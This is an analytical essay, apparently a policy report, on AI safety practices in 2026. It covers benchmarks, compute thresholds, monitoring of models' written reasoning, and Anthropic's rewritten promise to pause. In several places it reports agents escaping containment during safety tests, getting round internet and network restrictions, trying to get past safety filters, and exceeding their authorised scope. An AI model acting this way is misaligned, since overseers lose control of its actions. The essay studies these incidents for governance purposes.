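Developers probably keep old tests mainly to compare new models with older ones and with rivals' models. Adding a test is easy, and Anthropic's card for Opus 5 includes several new ones, such as DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks written from scratch. But dropping an old test can look like hiding a bad result. Outside groups also put work into particular tests. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the non-profit Center for AI Safety describes how it had to repair parts of the test's software and check its set-up by reproducing OpenAI's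 results for an earlier model in order to run the test for its public dashboard.

Developers have a reasonable case for still running outdated tests, though not for advertising the results. A very low score still shows that a model lacks an ability, and a sudden drop would show that something had gone wrong in training. But a high score no longer distinguishes a capable model from a dangerous one.

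To replace these tests, OpenAI, like Scale AI, wants more tests whose questions stay private, which would guard against leaks but make scores harder to check. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI already launched GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on an internal coding test whose contents no outsider can check. He proposes publishing every score with an audit trail that includes what reviewers removed and what the developer did to prevent leaks. That would help with public tests, but a private test would need a trusted outsider to do the checking.

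METR's time horizons have become less informative in a different way. A time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. Anthropic still cited the trend in June in *When AI builds itself*, putting the doubling time at roughly four months. That use is easier to defend than citing a coding score that is no longer informative, because the trend rests partly on earlier models that METR could measure well, and "at least 16 hours" is accurate as a lower bound.

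Longer tasks would extend the scale, but people have to do each one to find out how long it takes. Fifty tasks of about 160 hours, each attempted by three people, would take 24,000 hours of skilled work, or roughly twelve working years. The new tasks might become too easy for models before people had finished timing them.

### Safety tests timed to a public launch

In 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. Release was a sensible deadline then because the models mostly answered questions, and the main worry was what members of the public would ask them. By 2026, developers were giving agents tools and network access long before launch, and in that summer's incidents some agents broke out of containment during pre-release safety tests.

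Companies had partly anticipated this in their policies. METR found that companies that specify when they will evaluate a model typically include tests during training, before deployment and after it. Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training, although it makes its final decision on the version it intends to release. It also publishes a system card with each new model and, on a separate schedule, Risk Reports that cover all of its models. A Risk Report could therefore reveal a danger in a model that the company has no immediate plans to sell.

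The system card for Opus 5 includes evidence from Anthropic's internal use of the model. Monitoring caught the model occasionally trying to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely trying to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked. That could still mean up to 1,000 attempts in ten million outputs. Outsiders learned of these attempts on launch day, after staff had already been using the model.

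Testing before release continued after the incidents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that METR and another outside evaluator, Frontier Design, tested the company's next model in September, before it went on sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model still presents its results as "pre-deployment evaluations".

Governments have also been reinforcing the focus on testing before release. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the American testing institute added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026 to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. All of them provide for evaluation before public release. The White House became more interested in early access after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April because of the model's cyberattack capabilities.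 The president's order in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack, also concerned access before deployment.

Pre-release testing still serves its original purpose. Release multiplies the number of people who can misuse a model, and a developer that publishes the weights can't take them back. But a company designing its safety practices from scratch would probably also run some tests before using a new model on its own network. The existing norm doesn't cover this internal use, and a developer that passes every pre-release test could easily assume that it does.

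A launch also forces a decision, which may help explain why testing is still done at launch. Somebody has to approve the release by a particular day, and they need test results to do so. Nobody has to make a similar decision halfway through a training run unless a policy requires it.

### Legal thresholds set by training compute

Legislators chose the amount of computation used in training to decide which models their rules should cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's Senate Bill 53 applies to models above 10²⁶, ten times as many.

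The American number comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to CSIS, the order still inspired the thresholds in American state bills, so the figure has outlasted the rule it was written for.

In 2023 the amount of computation used to train a model was a fairly good guide to its ability, because developers improved their models mainly by training larger ones on more text. From late 2024 they put much more effort into later stages of training, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes, and let models work for longer on each question. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model that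 OpenAI had released about six months earlier. This is an estimate, because OpenAI has published neither figure. If it is right, a rule that ranks models by training compute would rank the weaker model higher.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how this could play out in law. Suppose an older model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly all of them in initial training. A newer model takes 5 × 10²⁵ in initial training and 4 × 10²⁵ in later stages, for a total of 9 × 10²⁵, and beats the older model on every test. Both exceed the European threshold, but only the older, weaker model exceeds California's. Counting the later stages doesn't solve the problem, because California's definition already includes them and the newer model still falls short.

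More efficient training pushes the same way. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace had continued for the three years after Biden's order, then by October 2026 a model equal to one that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take

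10²⁶ ÷ 2^(36/8) ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁴,

which is below even the European threshold. Their range for the halving time ran from five to fourteen months. At fourteen months the answer is about 1.7 × 10²⁵, so the model would count in Europe but fall well short of the line in California. Extending an old trend in this way is guesswork, but even the slow end of the range makes a considerable difference.

Neither threshold counts the computation a model uses when it runs, which can have a large effect on its performance. On FrontierBench, a set of 74 hard technical tasks, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored 25% at its low effort setting and 44.4% at a much higher one, with the same training compute in both cases.

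Rising training budgets have the opposite effect, pushing ordinary models past thresholds that once only the world's largest models reached. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many models while missing important ones.

The thresholds persist because they are law and stay in force until someone changes them, though both laws provide for revision. The European Commission can change its figure or designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. It is less certain why legislators chose an old number. They may have judged it good enough, or found it easier to copy a figure the industry already knew than to reopen the argument about where to set the threshold.

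Training compute also has advantages over the alternatives. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so the threshold can apply before anybody knows what the model can do. Measuring dangerous abilities takes expensive tests, and a law that applied only to models that failed them would first have to require the tests. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that compute should serve as a first filter for picking out models that need a closer look, and should not by itself determine what safeguards they need. A threshold used that way can be crude. The serious error is to set it too high, because then no one is obliged to examine a dangerous model that falls below it.

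### Reading a model's written reasoning

Since late 2024 the leading models have written out intermediate steps before giving an answer. Developers read these steps, usually with the help of another model, for signs that a model is cheating or planning something it shouldn't. They also try not to reward or punish a model in training for what it writes in its reasoning, so that the text remains useful as evidence. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere jointly recommended this monitoring and, unusually for people promoting a norm, warned from the start that the opportunity was fragile and might not last.

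In OpenAI's coding audit, a model's reasoning gave an early sign that answers had leaked into training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. OpenAI reports that on one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a software setting that the task had not explicitly asked for and recalled roughly which version had introduced it. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack depended on the same kind of record.

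OpenAI has since reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026. One model from one company does not establish a trend, and reduced monitorability can still leave plenty of useful evidence. To illustrate the loss with invented numbers, suppose 1% of an agent's runs involve misconduct, and the monitor catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of innocent runs. A flag then raises the chance that a run involved misconduct from 1% to about 45%, and a clean result lowers it to 0.2%. If the monitor catches only 40%, a flag still raises the chance to 29%, but a clean result lowers it only to 0.6%.

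An alarm keeps most of its value as evidence, but the absence of one becomes three times weaker as reassurance. A developer could therefore have good reason to keep reading a model's reasoning and still be wrong to use a clean record as its main argument that the model is safe. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 lists analyses of the model's internal workings among its checks on whether its assessment is reliable, so developers have other evidence, though it takes specialists to produce and interpret.

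Monitoring models' written reasoning and shielding it from training seems to persist because it still works and takes little extra effort, since the models write the text anyway. Shielding is the more vulnerable part because developers must give up a quick way of removing unwelcome reasoning, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a rival has done the same. A developer that gave up on monitoring would also lose its reason to shield the reasoning, and further training might then destroy whatever was still readable. The decline in Astra is therefore a better argument for shielding the reasoning more carefully than for giving up, at least until another method works as well.

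### A biological threshold that stays in 2021

OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability uses a baseline from 2021, when the public had no chatbots like today's. A novice without access to OpenAI's newest model could now use many others, so the baseline describes a situation that no longer exists.

That alone doesn't make the threshold outdated. The wording appears in the second version of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. The framework uses a reference point that was already about four years old and predated ChatGPT, which is very unlikely to be an oversight. The wording gives no reason for the choice, but the obvious inference is that it was meant to prevent what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep".

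Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each new model raises a novice's chance of success by 10% over the previous one, and that a company strengthens its safeguards when a model raises that chance by 25%. The third model passes this threshold when compared with the original baseline, because 1.1³ is about 1.33. But a company that compares each model only with its predecessor would never strengthen its safeguards, even though the eighth model more than doubles the original chance.

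The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the same problem in 1995. He argued that each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal, so a long decline looked like a series of small ones. Climate scientists avoid this problem by measuring warming against the late nineteenth century. That baseline is still useful even though the world has since warmed, because its purpose is to measure that warming.

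Other developers handle the baseline differently. Google DeepMind compares against a baseline without generative AI, which fixes the comparison without naming a year. In METR's excerpts, Microsoft's lowest risk level covers a model that gives only information "already publicly available", a category that grows as people publish more. Anthropic's threshold has no stated baseline, so the assessor must decide what to compare the model with.

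A fixed standard deserves to survive if it still tracks what people cared about when they set it. Holding the baseline at 2021 keeps the amount of help that triggers safeguards roughly the same. The legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations holds the amount of computation constant, but a model trained with that much computation can be increasingly dangerous. SWE-bench Verified kept the same 500 problems while models became more familiar with them. Whether a standard was fixed on purpose is a separate matter, since legislators also fixed their compute thresholds deliberately.

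Even so, the 2021 baseline has become harder to apply. A trial that measures how much a model helps novices needs a comparison group limited to the tools of 2021, but search engines now return answers written by AI, and the volunteers may already have learned some biology from a chatbot. Researchers can control what people use during an experiment more easily than what they already know. The comparison will increasingly depend on the assessors' judgement of what 2021 was like.

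The threshold also stops working as a warning once models have passed it. OpenAI began treating some of its models as "High" in this category in July 2025, as a precaution. After that, the threshold no longer separates a worrying new model from its predecessors, and its main use is to stop anyone from removing the safeguards on the grounds that rivals offer the same help. Anthropic acknowledges a similar change. It says it is difficult to tell with full confidence whether Opus 5 passes its threshold for help with known weapons, and it treats the model as though it does. The company explains that the exact answer matters less when the safeguards are already in place. That seems right as long as the safeguards remain, but a company that wanted to relax them for a weaker model would again need to know whether that model passes the threshold.

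### What holds each practice in place

| Practice | Main support | Is the attribution documented or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting SWE-bench Verified | Inertia | Inferred from Anthropic's continued reporting after the audit |
| Reporting SWE-bench Pro | Cost of replacement | Partly documented: OpenAI withdrew its recommendation without naming a successor |
| Citing METR's time horizons | Cost of replacement | Inferred from how long new tasks would take to time |
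| Testing before public release | Still works against misuse by outsiders | Inferred, though the continued testing is documented |
| Compute thresholds | Law | Documented, but legislators' reasons for choosing the figures are inferred |
| Reading a model's reasoning | Still works in part | Usefulness documented in particular cases; developers' motives inferred |
| The 2021 biological baseline | Still works, as a fixed reference point | Inferred from the wording and its date |

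SWE-bench Verified comes closest to a practice that has outlived its purpose. The organisation that created it audited it on a known date, and a leading developer was still reporting scores five months later. But "inertia" is the least certain label in the table, because a score of 96% also looks good in a launch document. Anthropic left that score out of its summary, which counts somewhat against the commercial explanation and suggests that the practice is fading as norms did in the laboratory, with people giving it a little less prominence each time.

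A practice's label can also change without anybody revising the practice. If a widely accepted successor to SWE-bench Pro appeared, replacing the benchmark would be much easier, and a developer that kept reporting the old score would be doing so from inertia or for advertising. The label on compute thresholds could change in the other direction if a legislature reviewed them and kept them as a crude first filter, because they would then have a current reason.

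## Why was the promise to pause rewritten when other commitments stayed?

A developer can keep running an old coding test with little effort, but if it keeps a promise to stop training, it could lose its place among the leading developers. Anthropic was the first developer to make such a promise, in 2023, and withdrew it in February 2026. It kept its existing safeguards and took on new duties to report on risk.

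### How firm the promise was

Anthropic (2023) introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment to a framework that would "evolve over time". When it announced the policy, Anthropic said it "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training if the company's models advanced faster than its safety procedures. Anthropic soon gave the pause more prominence, calling it perhaps the most notable part of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*. An early advocate of such policies argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that they made a pause more likely if a company couldn't put protections in place quickly enough, but that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation.

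The promise spread through the Seoul commitments, and by December 2025 eight of the twelve policies that METR compared had conditions for halting development. Meta's wording was among the firmest. In METR's excerpts, Meta says that if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company can't reduce the risk, "we will stop development".

Several companies had also included exceptions in their promises to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how Anthropic's exception widened. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have to press the American government to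 regulate. This clause was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be unconditional.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar clause in its main text. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements after confirming that the risks have really changed and publicly acknowledging the adjustment. Google DeepMind went further in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, where it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on what other developers did. By the time Anthropic rewrote its policy, two of its main rivals had already made their promises conditional, so the norm that had spread was closer to a conditional promise to pause than an unconditional one.

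### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) omits that sentence and separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Several of the hardest requirements moved to the industry recommendations, including security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model.

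The new policy still commits Anthropic to delaying a model in some circumstances. The table below sets these out for "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. The last row is an inference from the others.

| Situation | Does version 3.0 require a delay? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Yes, until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained or no longer has a significant lead |
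| Every competitor at that level can show that its risks are contained | Yes, until Anthropic matches them |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | No, but Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it |
| Competitors are close and at least one is careless | No |

The last situation most worries people who fear a race, and a single careless competitor is enough to create it. Anthropic later added, in version 3.1, that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. It had always had that freedom, and stating it gives outsiders no commitment to hold the company to.

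In place of the old promise, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risks. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the report needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to oversee the company. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, but it doesn't treat the goals as hard commitments.

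The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. If a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, the old policy required Anthropic to show in writing that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later without the threshold. The company is unlikely to have drafted a comprehensive rewrite in two weeks, so the announcement probably didn't cause the change. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which addressed some of what the written case would have covered. Still, the history resembles that of the 14-day limit on embryo research, which few people challenged until scientists could reach it.

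### Which condition had lapsed

Anthropic (2026) lists four hopes the company had for its original policy. It hoped the policy would push its own staff to build safeguards in time, and that rivals would adopt similar policies. It also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments that the danger was real. Finally, it hoped governments would be helping to provide safeguards by the time models needed ones that no single company could provide.

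By Anthropic's account, the first two hopes largely came true. Anthropic developed better filters against requests for help with weapons because of the policy, and rivals published similar frameworks. The other two did not. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that developers have released stronger models by the time the results are in. Meanwhile, the US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth.

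The main failures were therefore that testing did not produce the clear warning the promise relied on and that governments did not step in.

It is less certain that the competitive conditions behind the promise had changed. Version 3.0's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. But Anthropic concedes in the same passage that this situation "has not yet arisen". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, was blunter, telling *Time*, as quoted by Firstpost, that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators getting involved.

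Legal caution may also have played a part, since California's law makes a demanding promise riskier. But Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, which weakens this explanation, and it didn't list legal risk among its stated reasons.

The commitments that stayed did not depend on what rivals did. Anthropic had already built its existing safeguards and found them affordable, and they protect its models from misuse and theft. Publishing a framework is now a legal duty in some places. A safety officer and a channel for staff complaints cost little. A pause, by contrast, sets a developer back further the faster its rivals move, and most of the benefit disappears if they don't stop as well.

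### The case against the change

Williams and Freund of GovAI disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny. A pause would also have been a credible warning. A Risk Report in which Anthropic called the risks unacceptable and then justified going ahead would not have the same effect.

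They also worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. In the earlier example of twelve firms, the most committed firm could likewise do the most damage by leaving. They argue that if no company can solve the problem alone, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation. It could also have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals.

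Their main argument for the change is that the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or left the promise in the policy and used the escape clause when the time came. Relying on the escape clause would have given it a reason to understate how much its models added to the risk. The old policy had already created a similar incentive, because declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. Without that penalty, a company can describe its models' abilities more honestly.

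This is a good argument for removing a promise the company would not have kept. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would pause, but nobody knows whether it would have, because the company changed the rule before it had to choose. The rewrite left Anthropic's existing safeguards in place and reduced only what it might have to do in future.

### The pauses of 2026

Six months later both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their training. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had halted one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company also held back its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused the use of its riskier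 training environments for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI paused work again in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access on 20 September. OpenAI shut down the affected run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. On 28 September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

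Most of these decisions had a different trigger from the one in the 2023 promise, although they look like the behaviour it described. Under the promise, a company would stop when its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards, before anything had gone wrong. In August and September the companies stopped after agents had escaped their controls. A company that finds a hole in its testing environment has practical reasons to stop using that environment, whether or not it believes in a norm of pausing. The pauses lasted weeks and mostly covered the kinds of work that had failed.

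The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to the original promise, because OpenAI acted on test results before release. But OpenAI had not withdrawn its written policy, so it may simply have been following its own rules. Anthropic is the better test of whether the behaviour survived, because it had removed its promise. The evidence there is that Anthropic paused part of its training for several weeks.

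Employees may have influenced the pauses. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it within hours. Some people in the industry saw the training pauses as a direct result of the letter, though Fortune's example is a pseudonymous commentator who hoped the companies would act "proactively" next time. That suggests even a supporter of the letter thought the pauses were a reaction to events.

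Kaplan signed the letter, although he had said in February that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training. The two positions are compatible, since the signatories asked for a way to slow everyone down. Anthropic had already made a similar argument in a 2026 report. According to Fudan University's summary, the company proposed that leading laboratories coordinate a slowdown or pause, and thought that one laboratory stopping alone would achieve much less.

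Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, follows the same reasoning. According to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators inside each company, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Of these, Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators, a much smaller sacrifice than a slowdown. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match the commitment, which OpenAI has since done in part. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay.

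OpenAI's rivals did not stop when it did. Anthropic put Claude Opus 5.5 on sale on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause. That fits Anthropic's fear that a company that pauses alone falls behind, although neither company seems to have lost its place at the frontier because of a few weeks' delay.

Since October the companies have moved further towards outside checks and compulsory rules. OpenAI has made agreements with evaluators, the White House accord sets deadlines for hiring auditors, and Amodei has proposed a wait between models. None of these measures restores the old promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model is probably the best evidence that some willingness to pause outlasted the written commitment. It is still weak evidence for a norm, because disclosing the delay also helped Amodei's case for regulation.

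A norm of stopping after a serious loss of control may be forming. Both companies announced their pauses and explained them, which suggests they thought they owed outsiders an explanation. The companies' actions provide much less support for the older norm of stopping because a model has become too capable for its safeguards.

### Why organisations abandon practices

In *The Antecedents of Deinstitutionalization* (1992), the management scholar Christine Oliver identified political, functional and social pressures that lead organisations to give up established practices. Political pressure builds when people who oppose a practice gain influence, or when an organisation no longer depends on outsiders who expect it. Functional pressure comes from doubts about whether the practice is worthwhile. Social pressure builds when agreement on the practice breaks down, as when a merger or high turnover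 brings in people who never shared that agreement.

Functional pressure best explains the change at Anthropic. The company concluded that the thresholds did not produce clear evidence and that it could not meet the later requirements alone. One security standard it might eventually have needed was "currently not possible", according to a report by the research organisation RAND that Anthropic cites. Political pressure also contributed, because the federal government had lost interest in the kind of action a pause was meant to prompt.

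There is much less sign of social pressure. More than 1,100 employees, including three of Anthropic's leaders, signed a letter about slowing development, which they probably would not have done if agreement about the danger had broken down inside the companies. They still seem concerned but appear to have lost faith in the method. But this reading relies heavily on Anthropic's own account, and a company would rather say that a promise didn't work than that it had become too expensive.

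The political scientists Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn studied how norms between states decline in *Why international norms disappear sometimes* (2012). In their account, a norm starts to decline when actors challenge or break it. If nobody punishes them, others follow until the norm has lost its force. The norm may then give way to a competing one or disappear without a replacement. They expect a precise norm to disappear quickly when its surroundings are changing fast, whereas people can reinterpret a vague one little by little.

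Anthropic's case fits only part of this. It amended the rule openly before breaking it, so there was no violation for anyone to punish. A replacement was ready, namely the idea that companies should be open about risk and save their strictest measures for collective action. The theory does worst on speed. AI was changing fast, but the safeguards for the highest levels were vague, which should have favoured slow reinterpretation. Anthropic says it considered this route, defining the missing safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the intent of the policy.

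If Panke and Petersohn are right about what happens when a challenge to a norm goes unpunished, we should expect other companies to weaken their own promises to halt development. Critics complained about Anthropic's decision, but the company does not seem to have suffered much for it. It would support the theory if METR's next count of policies with conditions for halting development were well below eight.

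### How standards slip without a decision

Anthropic announced its decision and defended it in public. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how a standard can be lost more quietly. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to reach the rings, but from the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers sometimes found that it had.

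Vaughan found that they handled this damage in much the same way each time. They recognised it as a sign of danger, investigated, and concluded that the joint would still seal because the damage was within a margin they had calculated and there was a second ring behind the first. Managers then officially accepted the risk and the shuttle flew. When it came back safely, they came to expect that much damage and judged the next case against it.

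On the night before the last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that the below-freezing temperatures in the forecast could stop the rings from sealing. NASA had once required engineers to show that a flight was safe, but by then those who wanted a delay had to show that it was unsafe, and they had too little data on cold weather to do so. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the managers followed the rules and sincerely thought the launch was safe.

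Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the idea to AI companies. They also draw on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, and take four mechanisms from the research on such failures:

- **Production pressure** makes safety work look like an obstacle. AI developers race each other, and their governments are also competing.
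- **False assurance from prior success** treats the absence of a disaster as proof of safety. Each model that a company releases without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next.
- **Structural secrecy** keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, because large organisations divide up their work. At Three Mile Island, operators had got used to handling small faults informally, without reporting them. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who left AI companies saying that products came first.
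- **Erosion of independent oversight** happens when regulators come to rely on the industry they supervise. Boeing's own employees did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. AI developers write, run and enforce most of their own safety policies.

Events in 2026 partly support this. If California's allegations against OpenAI are true, the company's repeated losses of control during testing might have seemed tolerable, like the damaged O-rings, because nothing terrible had followed. But the companies did not treat the July attack as normal, since they stopped work and changed their procedures.

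Barkett and colleagues' paper is conceptual, and they state its limits. They chose the three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to failure. Many organisations under commercial pressure may have similar habits and never suffer a disaster. Barkett and colleagues also acknowledge that AI companies are more aware of the danger than NASA or Boeing were.

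### Learning or slipping

A careful company may have good reason to revise a safety policy, because an early rule can turn out to measure the wrong thing or take time away from better work. Barkett and colleagues accept that the changes in AI companies' policies are consistent with both learning and the normalisation of deviance, and they propose a study to separate the two. Researchers would collect every version of the companies' safety policies and model reports, code whether each change made the text stricter or more permissive, and compare the dates of the changes with those of safety incidents and competitive events. If companies are learning, changes should follow new information about safety. If they are normalising deviance, changes should follow moves by competitors, the wording should become more permissive, and the clauses about rivals should become more firmly established.

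Anthropic's changelog and list of updates show what the coding might look like. The classifications below are a rough illustration.

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Six months between full evaluations instead of three | New threshold for advancing AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define tests for the next level in advance | New threshold for helping states develop weapons |
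| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes more kinds of insider | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Regular Risk Reports |
| 3.2, April 2026 | None | Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside review |

The clause about rivals began as an emergency exception and became a principle that shapes the whole policy, as normalisation would predict. But Anthropic also added thresholds and new forms of review, which looks more like learning.

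Individual changes can be just as hard to classify. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its compliance and found several shortfalls, including a set of evaluations finished three days late and tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model could do. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and its new policy allowed more time between evaluations. This closely resembles the sequence Vaughan described, in which people find a departure from the rule, judge it harmless and change the rule. Yet Anthropic published the lapses, started tracking the missing techniques, and explained that the shorter interval had forced staff to rush. NASA's engineers documented their findings too, so openness alone doesn't show whether Anthropic was following the same pattern.

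The change in May 2025 is similar. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month that it first applied the standard to a model. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model. That may well be correct, but the timing is suspicious.

Timing by itself is weak evidence that a rival's launch prompted a revision, because AI companies release models so often. Suppose, for illustration, that on any given day there is an 80% chance that a rival has launched an important model in the previous two weeks. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. The chance that all eight revisions would follow a rival's launch within two weeks by luck alone would be about one in six (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). Researchers would have to compare the revision dates with dates when the policy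 didn't change, and the people coding the text shouldn't know when each version appeared.

Reversals would be more informative. A company that loosens a rule because conditions have changed should be willing to tighten it again if they change back, even if that is expensive. Under normalisation, the looser rule becomes the new starting point. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and still included the appendix on competitors. Since then, OpenAI has endorsed pacing, and the White House has persuaded the largest American developers to accept outside auditors. Two of the conditions that Anthropic blamed for the rewrite have therefore improved a little. Its next major revision should offer some evidence of whether the promise to pause can come back.
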